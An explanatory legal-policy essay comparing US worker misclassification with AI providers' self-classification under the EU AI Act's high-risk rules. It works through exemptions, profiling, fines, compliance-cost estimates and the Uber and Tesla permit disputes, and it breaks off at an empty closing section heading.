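# Self-classification by AI developers and the lessons of worker misclassification

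## Legal categories and who applies them first

Under self-classification, a regulated party decides, at least at first, which legal category it or its product belongs to. Employment law has long relied on self-classification, and the newer law on artificial intelligence does too.

In each of the following examples, a company decides which legal category applies, and no official takes part. An American delivery company takes on a driver and gives her an agreement that describes her as an independent contractor, meaning someone in business for herself. She signs, and the company leaves her off its payroll. In the second example, a software company sells European employers a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, normally classifies systems used for employment decisions as "high-risk", the category that carries the Act's main duties.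 Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that there is an exception for systems that are unlikely to do serious harm, and that a system can qualify if it does not "materially influence the outcome" when someone makes the decision. The software company records its conclusion that the exception covers its tool because a recruiter always makes the final choice.

Both labels could be wrong. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports that under the draft a recruitment tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even if a human makes the final one. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Myths and Facts* lists as a myth the belief that signing a contractor agreement makes someone a contractor. The driver still goes without overtime pay from her first week. The software company's label will start to matter later, when the high-risk duties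 on standalone systems take effect. They were originally due in August 2026, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

A legal category carries a set of duties that apply in full or not at all, so a small difference in the facts near the border can make a large difference in cost. The border usually has a reason behind it. In *Gig-Economy Myths and Missteps*, Levine (2025) attributes the American distinction between employees and contractors to employees' economic dependence on a firm and its control over their work, which leave them open to exploitation. On this account, genuine contractors need less protection because they are independent businesses. A firm that controls its workers as an employer would, but avoids an employer's duties, gets the benefits of both categories.

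### What employee status brings

The list of duties in the United States is long. The table's entries on wages, leave and insurance come from the Department of Labor, the tax rates come from *Topic no. 751, Social Security and Medicare withholding rates* by the IRS, the federal tax agency, and the last three rows come from Levine.

| | Employee | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | Firm must pay at least the federal minimum | No minimum |
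| Overtime | One and a half times the regular rate beyond 40 hours a week | None |
| Social Security and Medicare tax | Firm pays 6.2% (on wages up to $184,500 in 2026) and 1.45%; the worker pays matching amounts | Firm pays nothing |
| Unemployment insurance | Firm pays federal and state tax; the worker can claim after a lay-off | Firm pays nothing; the worker can claim only if the state agency rejects the label |
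| Injury at work | Workers' compensation | None |
| Family and medical leave | Up to 12 weeks, unpaid, with the job protected | None |
| Discrimination | Federal employment discrimination statutes apply | They do not |
| Collective bargaining | A right under federal law | No such right |
| Work expenses | Firm pays or reimburses | Worker pays |

A rough calculation gives the scale. Suppose the driver works 50 hours a week for 50 weeks at $20 an hour. As a contractor she costs the company $50,000. As an employee, assuming no exemption applies, she earns an extra $10 for every hour beyond 40, or $5,000 over the year. The company then owes 7.65% of $55,000 in Social Security and Medicare tax, about $4,208, plus federal unemployment tax, which the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Tax Topic* puts at a maximum of $42 per employee per year in most states. The difference is about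 $9,250, before state unemployment tax and workers' compensation. (A contractor with bargaining power might demand a higher rate to make up for this. Many have none.)

The driver pays some of that money instead, because a contractor owes the entire Social Security and Medicare contribution, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025), an independent office within the IRS.

Federal wage law, federal tax law and the state insurance schemes each define employment differently, so a driver can be a contractor under one statute and an employee under another. Wage law has the broadest definition of the three, and it covers most workers.

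### Why the first label usually stands

For both workers and AI systems, officials expect the firm to classify first. The U.S. Department of Labor says employers "are responsible for determining" a worker's status under federal wage law. The IRS tells businesses to weigh the facts of the relationship and document the factors they used. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are partly meant to help providers, the companies that develop AI systems and market them under their own names, assess those systems themselves.

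In employment law, the label a firm gives a worker has almost no formal weight, though it matters a great deal in practice. Status depends on the facts of the relationship, and a worker who is an employee under wage law cannot waive that status.

The labour law scholar Davidov argues in *Using AI to Mitigate the Employee Misclassification Problem* that employers have the power to set what he calls the default legal status, "the status that applies to a worker until a court rules otherwise". Three problems combine to give them this power. The tests for employee status are vague, so a worker often cannot tell whether the label is illegal. Employers know the law better and can make the contract a condition of getting the work. Suing is expensive, and future employers may regard a worker who sues as a troublemaker. None of these problems would be enough alone, since a worker facing a vague test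 could at least find out her legal status if she had a free lawyer.

Davidov's point is that the driver must start a proceeding, pay for it and wait, while the company can carry on as before. For tax purposes, either side can more cheaply ask the IRS for an official determination on Form SS-8, but the agency warns that an answer can take at least six months, and many drivers will have left by then.

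### Mistakes, strategies and the space between

Misclassification means placing a worker or a system in the wrong legal category. The Department of Labor traces it to two causes, misreading the rules and intentionally disregarding them. Honest misclassification comes from misreading, as when a bakery owner wrongly believes that a driver who uses her own van must be a contractor. In strategic misclassification, the firm knowingly picks the category with lighter obligations because it costs less. A courier company might fix its drivers' routes and hours, know that this points to employment, and still issue contractor agreements to save the payroll tax. The two can look identical from outside because both involve the same contract and the same missing tax payments. The difference matters legally because the IRS can relieve a firm of back employment taxes if it had a reasonable basis for its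 choice and treated similar workers consistently.

The kind of test determines how much room a firm has for either. A multi-factor test weighs several considerations together, none of them decisive alone. For example, the federal wage rule that the U.S. Department of Labor announced on 19 November 2026 uses five factors, with most weight on control over the work and on the worker's own opportunity for profit or loss. A bright-line test depends on one or a few facts that anyone can check without weighing. An employer, for instance, generally owes federal unemployment tax once it pays $1,500 in wages in a calendar quarter. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that stands unless the party who disputes it proves otherwise. Under California's ABC test, a worker counts as an employee unless the hiring firm proves three conditions. A presumption can be combined with either kind of test, and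 it determines who loses when the evidence is thin.

Firms can also change the facts, and "misclassification" doesn't adequately describe this. Davidov uses a hypothetical law under which anyone who works at least 20 hours a week for the same client is an employee. A delivery company that stops running deliveries and buys the service from an established courier business, which employs its own drivers, has avoided the rule lawfully, and nobody should mind. A company that works its drivers 30 hours a week and records 15 has evaded it. It is less clear how to judge a company that caps every driver at 19 hours.

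Legal scholars call this third kind of conduct avoision. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) apply the idea to the AI Act. To qualify, the conduct must comply with the letter of the law, run against its purpose, and make economic sense for the firm, for example by cutting compliance costs. One of their precedents is a 2001 Chrysler model, designed so that it counted as a light truck and escaped the stricter American environmental rules for passenger cars.

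The CV-ranking tool shows how the three might look in software. If the company removes the ranking function and sells a program that only converts CVs into a common format, it has probably left the high-risk category honestly. If it keeps the ranking and records that the tool does not rank anyone, it is lying. The harder case is a company that keeps the ranking but requires a recruiter to click "approve" on each shortlist. Yew and colleagues call this a human veneer, and they worry that people over-rely on AI advice, so the applicants' prospects may be much the same as before. They discuss it mainly as a way to escape the Act's definition of an AI system, but it could also support a claim to the "no material influence" exception. On Angene's account of the draft guidelines, a final human decision would not be enough to earn the exception. If a court agreed, a company that claimed the exception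 on this basis would have misclassified its tool.

The line between avoision and misclassification depends on the legal test. A 19-hour contract defeats an hours rule but achieves little against a test that looks at the whole relationship. For this reason, Davidov thinks legislatures were right to leave courts some discretion, even though that discretion also makes the law hard for workers to read. For the AI Act, nearly all of this is still prediction. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under the Act when they wrote, and they argue largely from other industries. This scarcity is weak evidence either way because the high-risk duties have not yet begun.

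### Two kinds of error

Even when everyone applies it in good faith, any test will sort some cases wrongly, either by excluding cases that belong in the category or by including cases that do not.

When a test fails to identify an employee, she is the first to suffer, losing wages and insurance. Law-abiding competitors are also at a disadvantage because they bid for the same work with higher labour costs, and the Department of Labor estimates that misclassification costs federal and state governments billions of dollars a year in tax revenue. When the test for high-risk AI fails to identify a CV tool, job applicants are at risk, because the tool may have sorted them without the checks that the Act would have required.

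Classifying too broadly also harms people, which critics of loose classification can be quick to forget. A bookkeeper with six clients may lose one who fears that a court will call her an employee. Davidov concedes that genuine contractors could lose work in close cases under stricter arrangements, including his own proposal. In AI, the developer bears the expense first. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. Those are upper figures, but expenses that high could keep a small company from selling a harmless product in Europe.

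Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If the hypothetical threshold were cut from 20 hours to 15, the law would cover the 19-hour drivers, but also a freelance designer who works two full days a week for one client. No threshold eliminates both errors, so the choice depends on how bad each one is.

In self-classification, it matters who notices an error. A firm that wrongly puts itself in a category with heavier obligations notices the extra cost immediately and has good reason to object, hire a lawyer or lobby. A firm that wrongly chooses a lighter category saves money, and the people who lose may not know that anything has happened. Without outside intervention, self-classification should therefore correct errors that burden firms much faster than errors that benefit them, even if most firms were honest.

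### The parallel, and where it is loose

Worker classification and AI classification are comparable because, in both, the party that would pay more under the stricter category chooses the label and has the relevant facts. A delivery company would owe overtime and payroll tax if its drivers were employees. It also drafts their contracts and has the dispatch records that show who controls a driver's day. Similarly, a company whose software ranks job applicants would bear the cost of compliance if the software fell into the stricter category, and it both writes the assessment and knows how the ranking affects a shortlist. The comparison is not a claim about motives, and it does not require workers and software to have anything else in common.

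The analogy between worker misclassification and AI self-classification is weaker when it comes to who can challenge the label. A driver knows her hours and who gives her orders, so she holds a good part of the evidence. A job applicant rejected through an AI hiring tool usually sees little more than the rejection. The employer that bought the tool knows how its recruiters use it, but has little reason to press for a high-risk label, because that label brings duties for employers as "deployers", the EU AI Act's term for those who use a system.

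Scale, however, may make an AI provider's misclassification easier to correct than an employer's. Courts usually have to examine each worker's situation separately, as Davidov notes, so a victory for one driver may do nothing for the next. A provider's label covers a whole product, so a single successful challenge to the CV tool could correct the classification for every applicant it ranks.

The biggest difference may be the evidence each test relies on. The new American wage rule gives actual practice more weight than what a contract would allow, so the delivery company can settle little through the wording of its contracts. High-risk status under the AI Act depends on a system's intended use, which is usually judged from the provider's own instructions, marketing and technical documents. The software company therefore writes much of the evidence that anyone else would have to use to check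 its classification.

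## AI rules that leave classification to the developer

The company that sells the CV-ranking tool must apply the test for high-risk systems in Article 6 of the AI Act before the first sale. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product that EU safety law already covers, or because it serves a use listed in the Act. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it plays only a minor part in a decision, but never if it profiles people.

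These rules apply only if the program is an AI system. The Act's definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A tool that learned from an employer's past hiring how to score applicants clearly fits. A script that rejects everyone without a driving licence probably doesn't, because a person wrote the rule and the software infers nothing.

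### The product route

For products, the European Commission's *Article 6* sets two conditions that must both hold. The AI system must be a safety component of a product that falls under one of the EU laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the legal requirements. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that suggests diagnoses from patient data. If its intended purpose makes it a medical device, medical device law and the AI Act both apply.

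This rule does not cover the CV-ranking tool, because the tool is not a medical device or part of a lift. The company could not change that by describing the tool differently.

For companies that do make such products, the wording of a manual began to matter more in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of "safety component". The old definition covered parts that fulfil a safety function and parts whose failure endangers people or property, but did not explain what a safety function was. Under the new definition, a part has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. Recital 7, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, adds that the provider determines this purpose. A new paragraph in Article 6 also excludes systems that serve solely for non-safety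 aspects of areas such as convenience, service efficiency or quality control.

In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component under any interpretation, while software that decides which car answers a call normally isn't. The manufacturer might also add a system that predicts when brake parts will wear out. This system has a safety function if the manufacturer sells it as a way to prevent accidents, but the same code looks like performance optimisation if the manufacturer sells it as a way to cut maintenance bills.

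Whatever the provider intends, a system counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. For the brake predictor, this depends on whether a missed warning would put passengers at risk or routine inspections would catch the worn part anyway. An engineer can investigate that without relying on the manufacturer's marketing. Recital 7 is therefore a smaller concession than it first appears, although the manufacturer is still the first to decide whether the system qualifies.

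### The use route

Under the second route, an honest description of the CV-ranking tool puts it on the list of high-risk uses. The list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, has eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice, with specific uses under each. Point 4(a) covers systems "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons", including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates.

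The provider influences the classification through the words "intended to be used", because the intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its own documents. If an employer uses the tool for another purpose, and the provider could reasonably have foreseen it, the Act's term for this is "reasonably foreseeable misuse". In principle, misuse by a customer does not make the provider's original classification wrong.

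Nannini and colleagues argue that software that screens CVs or ranks candidates falls within point 4(a) of Annex III regardless of how its provider characterises the technology. Calling the tool an agent, an assistant or a matching engine does seem to make no difference, because Annex III lists uses rather than technologies. Describing the tool's use differently, however, might change its classification.

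Suppose the company relaunches the software as "document search for business". It indexes any collection of files and returns those that best match a query, and the manual covers contracts and invoices. A recruiter who pastes in a job description still gets applicants' CVs in order of fit. If none of the company's published documents include hiring among the software's uses, the company can argue that recruitment was never an intended purpose. That argument would fail under the European Commission's draft guidelines if the terms of service excluded hiring but the marketing promoted the software for it.

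Professional advice has sometimes favoured the less strict category. Before the draft guidelines came out, the law firm Ropes & Gray told clients that workplace AI tools were generally not high-risk when employers used them in connection with hiring and firing decisions, though it warned that this was not clear-cut. The tools it meant included ones that draft job adverts and annual reviews, which is very different from ranking applicants. A provider looking for reassurance might apply the advice to ranking tools too.

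### Four conditions for an exception

Once the company accepts that its tool is on the list, it can turn to the Article 6(3) exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions. The examples in the table come from recital 53 of the Act, and the last column applies each condition to the CV-ranking tool.

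| The system is intended to... | Example in the recital | What the company would have to claim |
|---|---|---|
| (a) perform a narrow procedural task | Turning unstructured data into structured data, or finding duplicates | Ranking is a kind of sorting |
| (b) improve the result of a completed human activity | Improving a text that someone has already drafted | Recruiters rank the applicants first and the tool refines their work |
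| (c) detect decision-making patterns, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it | Finding anomalies in a teacher's grading | The tool runs only after recruiters have assessed everyone |
| (d) perform a preparatory task for an assessment | Indexing, searching or linking files | Ranking only prepares the ground for the recruiter |

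All four conditions depend on what the system "is intended to" do, not on who makes the final decision. The company had based its exception on the fact that a recruiter always chooses, but that alone meets none of the conditions. It would have to reframe this as a claim about the tool's task, most obviously under condition (d). Conditions (b) and (c) fit poorly because the tool is marketed as a way to avoid having someone read all the CVs first.

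The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of draft examples, classifies a ranking tool as high-risk because recruiters rely on its scores as a primary input, even though they can override it. It also treats a tool that finds profiles matching a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist as high-risk. It exempts a tool that only organises the information in CVs into a database that recruiters can search. These examples leave unclear how to classify a database that lists search results by relevance, which is roughly what "document search for business" would be. A manual could present it as either an exempt searchable database or a high-risk shortlisting tool.

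### Whether the provider must also measure risk

The wording of Article 6(3) has led to disagreement about what the provider has to assess. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) interprets it as requiring an assessment of the risk in the concrete application, and treats the four conditions as indications that the risk is not significant. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but the paper points out that no official method exists for calculating it. A provider could therefore pick the method that gives the answer it wants, which the paper calls "risk hacking".

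They point out that the probability of harm depends on which event the provider counts, so very different figures can be accurate for the same tool. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the CV-ranking tool buries one good application in every 1,000. The probability of harm per application is 0.1%, which sounds negligible. But an employer that receives 10,000 applications a year should expect ten such errors, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in the year is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%.

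Gasiola and colleagues also describe a cruder method. A provider can collect very little data, observe no harm, and assign zero probability to anything it has not observed, which makes the estimated risk zero too. They suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, since no single one suits every case.

The European Commission's draft guidelines instead treat meeting one condition as enough, with no separate assessment of risk, even though some risk may remain. The wording of Article 6 supports this reading, since the exception applies "where any of the following conditions is fulfilled". If the courts agree, providers will have much less opportunity for risk hacking at this step. Their description of the task will then matter more, because there will be no risk estimate to contradict it.

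### The override for profiling

A listed system that "performs profiling of natural persons" is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Unlike those conditions, which concern what a system is intended to do, the word "performs" makes this rule depend on what the system does.

The AI Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. On its plain wording, this definition covers the CV-ranking tool, which automatically processes the personal data in CVs to score how well each applicant would do a job. The company therefore cannot use any of the four exceptions, even though a recruiter makes the final decision.

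This step is the hardest for the company to avoid through wording, but it might claim that the tool compares the words in a CV with the words in an advert, and so evaluates documents rather than people. The European Commission accepts in its draft that merely classifying people by characteristics such as age or sex is not necessarily profiling. It also tells providers to determine whether their system is "intended to be used" to evaluate personal aspects, which reintroduces the provider's intention into a rule that had left it out. A court that kept to the verb in the Act would look at how the software treats applicants, and the company's claim would then be difficult to sustain for a tool that learned its scores from past hiring decisions.

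The Commission's draft example of a CV-ranking tool relies on the influence of the rankings and, oddly, does not mention profiling. Profiling appears in a nearby example about background checks, where the software sorts applicants into low, medium and high risk.

### The written assessment

If the company still believes an exception applies, it must document its assessment in an exemption declaration before it puts the tool on the market. According to the European Commission's draft, the declaration should describe the tool's intended purpose, explain why the tool falls under Annex III, name the condition that applies and give reasons, and explain why the tool does not perform profiling. The company must also register the tool in an EU database and hand over the assessment if a national authority requests it.

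Nobody has to approve the declaration before the first sale. While the declaration stands, employers who use the tool are also exempt from the obligations that apply to deployers of high-risk systems.

The duty to document applies only to a provider who considers that a system "referred to in Annex III" is not high-risk. If a provider concludes that its system isn't on the list at all, Article 6 does not require it to write anything down. For the company with the CV-ranking tool, "this is document search, and hiring is not its purpose" is a bolder claim than "this is a hiring tool, but it only does preparatory work", yet it creates less paperwork and puts nothing in the database.

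### Start dates and older systems

Providers don't have to write exemption declarations yet, because in 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed the part of the Act that includes Article 6. The high-risk rules will apply to systems on the Annex III list from 2 December 2027, and to systems that are high-risk through the product route from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards telling providers how to meet the requirements were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems.

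The start date also helps determine which high-risk systems the rules cover. A system already on the market when the rules begin stays outside them until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to Recital 39 of the 2026 Regulation, the grace period covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the start date can keep selling identical units without new obligations.

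The company could therefore launch its CV-ranking tool in November 2027, concede that it is high-risk, and still have no provider obligations under the high-risk rules as long as the design stays the same. But software rarely stays the same for long, and each time the company retrains the ranking model, it will be the first to decide whether the change is significant. A firm that wanted to stay exempt from those obligations would have a reason to call every update minor.

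### Types and roles

Article 6 applies to AI systems. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models that many systems run on. Nannini and colleagues stress that when a product is built on another company's model, the model and the system are regulated separately, often with a different company responsible for each.

Suppose an AI laboratory supplies a language model, the software company builds its CV-ranking tool on it, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to hire staff. The laboratory must provide documentation and comply with copyright law when training the model. It has extra duties if the model counts as a "systemic risk", which depends partly on a compute threshold. The software company is the provider of the system, so it classifies the tool under Article 6, and the laboratory does not have to classify the model. The supermarket is a deployer,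 and if the tool is high-risk, its duties are lighter than the software company's.

These roles can change. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The last change may be the easiest to make by accident. For example, a supermarket manager who sets up a general office chatbot to rank job applicants could unknowingly make the chain the provider of a high-risk system.

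The chatbot's maker then stops being the provider of that specific system. It must normally give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. The European Parliament and Council spelled out those duties in 2026 but kept an exemption for a maker that has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Such a statement is easy to write. It supports the maker's claim that hiring was never an intended purpose and removes the duty to help the new provider. The supermarket then has to prove that the software meets high-risk requirements without the documents that would show how it works.

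Such a sentence can be legitimate, because the maker of a general tool cannot foresee everything its customers will do. Nannini and colleagues describe a dilemma for companies that sell general-purpose platforms for AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. Such a company might restrict the platform's intended purpose, both by contract and by technical means, or design for the most demanding category it can foresee. Technical restrictions make the first option credible, because a chatbot that refuses to score applicants is evidence that its maker meant what the contract says. A clause that nobody enforces may show only that the maker wanted legal protection.

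### Uber and Tesla in California

Years before the AI Act, California had a dispute about how developers classify their own systems. The state required a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. Its definition of these vehicles covered technology capable of driving without a person's active physical control or monitoring. Permit holders had to report crashes and each time a human took over from the software.

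In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos. It had an employee at the wheel of each car but no permit. Uber argued that the cars could not drive without someone monitoring them, so they were not "autonomous" under the state's definition. It compared them to Teslas with Autopilot driver-assistance software, which owners could use without a permit.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles rejected the argument. Other companies were testing similar cars, also with a person at the wheel, and had obtained permits. If a human monitor had taken a car outside the definition, the rules for testing with a driver would have covered almost nothing. Within about a week the department revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved its test cars to Arizona. Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017.

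Tesla made a similar argument with more success. In letters to the department in late 2020, it described the city-driving feature of its "Full Self-Driving" software as a Level 2 driver-assistance system on the industry's scale from 0 to 5, meaning that the driver must supervise at all times. Under this description, the feature fell outside the rules for testing autonomous vehicles and their reporting requirements. The department said in early 2022 that it was reconsidering its position, but the case it brought that July was about advertising and accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving".

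In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative law judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive, but gave Tesla time to make changes before any suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had made the changes and that the licence would not be suspended. The advertising case did not decide whether the software was autonomous under the testing rules.

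California's permit rule depended on what the technology could do, so Tesla's advertising did not affect its classification. Under the AI Act, a provider's sales materials can affect how a system is classified, because they are part of the evidence for its intended purpose. If the software company promises employers that its tool will find their best hire, an authority can cite that promise to challenge a declaration that the tool only organises files.

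## When misclassifying pays, and how much is honest error

Suppose the company that sells the CV-ranking tool knows perfectly well that the tool is high-risk, and is deciding whether to write an exemption declaration anyway. Compliance would cost it an amount C. If it writes the declaration and no authority ever checks, it pays nothing. If an authority catches it, which happens with probability p, it pays a fine F and still has to comply, so its bill is F + C. On average, misclassifying pays when

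C > p(F + C)

and the break-even probability of detection is

C / (F + C).

With a compliance cost of €30,000 and a fine of €100,000, the break-even probability is 23%, so an authority would have to catch nearly one in four such companies before honest classification became cheaper. With a fine of €15 million, the break-even probability falls to 0.2%, or one company in 500.

A company that calculates whether misclassifying pays will use the fine it expects to pay, not the legal maximum of €15 million. Anyone who puts the maximum into the formula will wrongly conclude that the AI Act hardly needs inspectors.

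### The fine a company can expect

Article 99 of the Act sets three tiers of fines. Yew and colleagues put the highest, for prohibited practices, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) puts fines for breaches in the high-risk category at up to €15 million or 3%. AI Audits EU's *EU AI Act statistics* puts the lowest tier, for giving authorities incorrect information, at €7.5 million or 1%.

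A large company faces the higher of the two limits, and a small or medium-sized company faces the lower. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended the lower limit to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" firms for the two lower tiers. The table applies these rules to two invented companies.

| Infringement | Legal limits | Maximum for a large company with €10 billion turnover | Maximum for a small company with €2 million turnover |
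|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €700 million | €140,000 |
| Most other duties, including high-risk ones | €15 million or 3% | €300 million | €60,000 |
| Incorrect information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million | €20,000 |

If the CV-ranking company is the small one, its maximum fine for ignoring the high-risk duties is €60,000, and its break-even probability is 33% instead of 0.2%. The penalty could be lower, because Article 99 lets Member States provide for warnings and non-monetary measures and requires them to consider a smaller firm's economic viability when they impose penalties. A €30,000 fine would raise the break-even probability to 50%. No authority has yet fined anyone for breaching the high-risk duties, which don't start until December 2027, so every company has to guess its likely penalty.

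### Delay, reputation and competitors

The formula treats compliance as a one-off cost, but much of the cost recurs. Suppose it is €30,000 a year, and an authority catches the small company after three years and makes it comply from then on. The company has saved €90,000 and is fined at most €60,000, so it comes out at least €30,000 ahead even though detection was certain. An order to withdraw the tool could reverse this, as could separate fines for several infringements. Delay is worth less to a delivery company, because a driver who wins her case can usually claim some years of unpaid overtime, while a software company doesn't have to pay later for the testing it skipped.

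Reputational damage, by contrast, makes misclassifying less attractive. If employers would cancel €300,000 of profitable contracts on learning that the company had lied about its tool, adding that loss to the fine lowers the break-even probability from 33% to about 8%. For a company with well-known customers, this may be a bigger deterrent than Article 99. But it depends on customers caring about the lie, and a customer that bought the tool partly because it came without deployer duties may not care much.

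Competitors who misclassify make honesty more expensive. They can charge less, and they can tell employers that their tools bring no high-risk paperwork. If the honest company loses L in profit to them, and R is the damage to its reputation if caught misclassifying, the condition becomes

C + L > p(F + R + C + L).

With L at €60,000, a fine of €60,000 and no reputational damage, the break-even probability is 60%. Misclassification can encourage more misclassification, since every company that switches to the lighter label increases the losses of those that haven't. Each switch may also make detection less likely for each company, if the number of inspectors stays the same.

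### What compliance costs

Published estimates of C range from about €10,000 to €400,000 per system, and most of them come from the same study. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission, estimated the annual cost of meeting five planned requirements for an AI product that cost €170,000 to develop. Robustness and accuracy cost the most (€10,733), followed by human oversight (€7,764), documentation (€4,390), information for users (€3,627) and training data (€2,763). The total is €29,277, or 17% of the development cost.

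This is the 17% that Yew and colleagues cite. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply by the think tank that led the study, points out that the full percentage applies only to a company that does not already meet any of the requirements. Any competent developer tests its product for accuracy, even if the law doesn't require it. After allowing for such work and for learning over time, Renda and colleagues expected costs to be about 36% lower, which would bring the total to roughly €18,700.

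The €400,000 figure came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act. CEPS suspects that the Center added two of the study's numbers: up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system (a company's documented procedures for controlling how it designs and tests products) and €71,400 a year to maintain it. A company pays the full cost only if it has no such system, and it can spread most of that cost over later products.

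The European Commission's estimate is much lower. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) restates the 2021 figure of about €10,000 as a theoretical maximum for companies that follow standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. Much of the gap comes from the cost of a quality management system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had such a system, and thought including it would be "misleading".

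| Estimate | Cost per system | Break-even probability if the fine is €60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | €10,000 | 14% |
| Renda and colleagues, after allowances | €18,700 | 24% |
| Renda and colleagues, before allowances | €29,277 | 33% |
| Center for Data Innovation | €400,000 | 87% |

The Commission's assumption looks reasonable for an established medical software firm. It looks optimistic for a start-up with one hiring tool, since the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Renda and colleagues report one expert's estimate that setting one up in an organisation with 100 employees costs €80,000 to €160,000. The 2026 amendments let smaller firms use simpler documentation and quality management, which should lower C. The same regulation therefore reduced both the maximum fine for small mid-caps and what they gain by misclassifying, and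 it is unclear which effect is larger.

All these figures are forecasts about a draft law, and they leave out some costs, since Renda and colleagues excluded outside legal advice. In 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that there were still "no reliable calculations" of compliance costs. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, gives a higher estimate of €320,000 to €600,000 for the initial cost to a 50-person maker of AI for regulated products. A small firm without existing procedures could well face a six-digit cost, but the evidence for that is thin.

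Compliance costs are a much smaller share of project spending for developers of large general-purpose models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated them at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, under the strictest draft then being considered. Savings that small are a weak motive for seeking a lighter category, but a developer may have other reasons, such as releasing a model sooner or disclosing less about it.

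In the earlier employment example, the company saves about $9,250 a year by misclassifying the driver, or 18.5% of the $50,000 it pays her as a contractor. Unlike the software company's costs, this saving grows with every worker, reaching $1.85 million a year with 200 drivers. If the penalty is k times the saving, the company breaks even when its probability of being caught is 1/(k + 1), whatever the size of the fleet. A penalty equal to the saving therefore deters only if authorities or courts catch at least half of all offenders. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to be nine times the saving.

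### Davidov's explanation, applied to AI

Worker misclassification is common, though estimates vary with the definition. Davidov cites a 2015 survey of about 36,000 workers in the EU, which suggested that 32% of self-employed people without staff were really employees. Another 15% were doubtful cases because they met two of three signs of dependence: a single client, no authority to hire, and no say in important strategic decisions. The two groups together came to 56% in the United Kingdom, while the charity Citizens Advice estimated bogus self-employment there at 10.4%.

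Davidov attributes this persistence to the three problems that let employers set the default status: unclear tests, barriers to individual claims and unequal bargaining power. Some workers like being classified as contractors at first because their net pay is higher. Inspectors seldom catch the misclassification, since no state authority has a record of these workers as employees. Even when a worker wins, the employer can make small changes to its model and force the next worker to start again. Davidov's example is the delivery company Deliveroo, which changed its contracts during the litigation over its riders' status.

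The rules for classifying AI are unclear in almost the same way. A provider can exploit uncertainty over whether a ranked database is a shortlisting tool, much as an employer exploits uncertainty about "control". The uncertainty also harms some providers, since a small software company may understand Article 6 no better than a driver understands wage law.

The barriers to individual claims apply to AI too, and may be worse. The AI Act lets people complain to an authority, which is cheaper than suing. But a driver who proves that she is an employee can recover wages, while an applicant who proves that a CV tool was high-risk gets no compensation under the Act, so few people will investigate a software company's paperwork. The applicant may get some compensation under discrimination law if the tool treated her unfairly because of, say, her sex, but that is a separate case that needs different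 evidence.

The comparison fails on bargaining power. The applicant has no contract with the provider and never bargained over its label or agreed to it. The provider does bargain with the employer that buys the tool, but that employer may be far larger than the provider. A supermarket chain could insist on a properly documented high-risk system, or on one that brings it no extra duties, in which case both parties would want the same wrong classification. In AI, the provider's power over the default therefore comes less from a stronger bargaining position than from the Act, which lets it classify first without anyone's approval.

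### How much of it is honest

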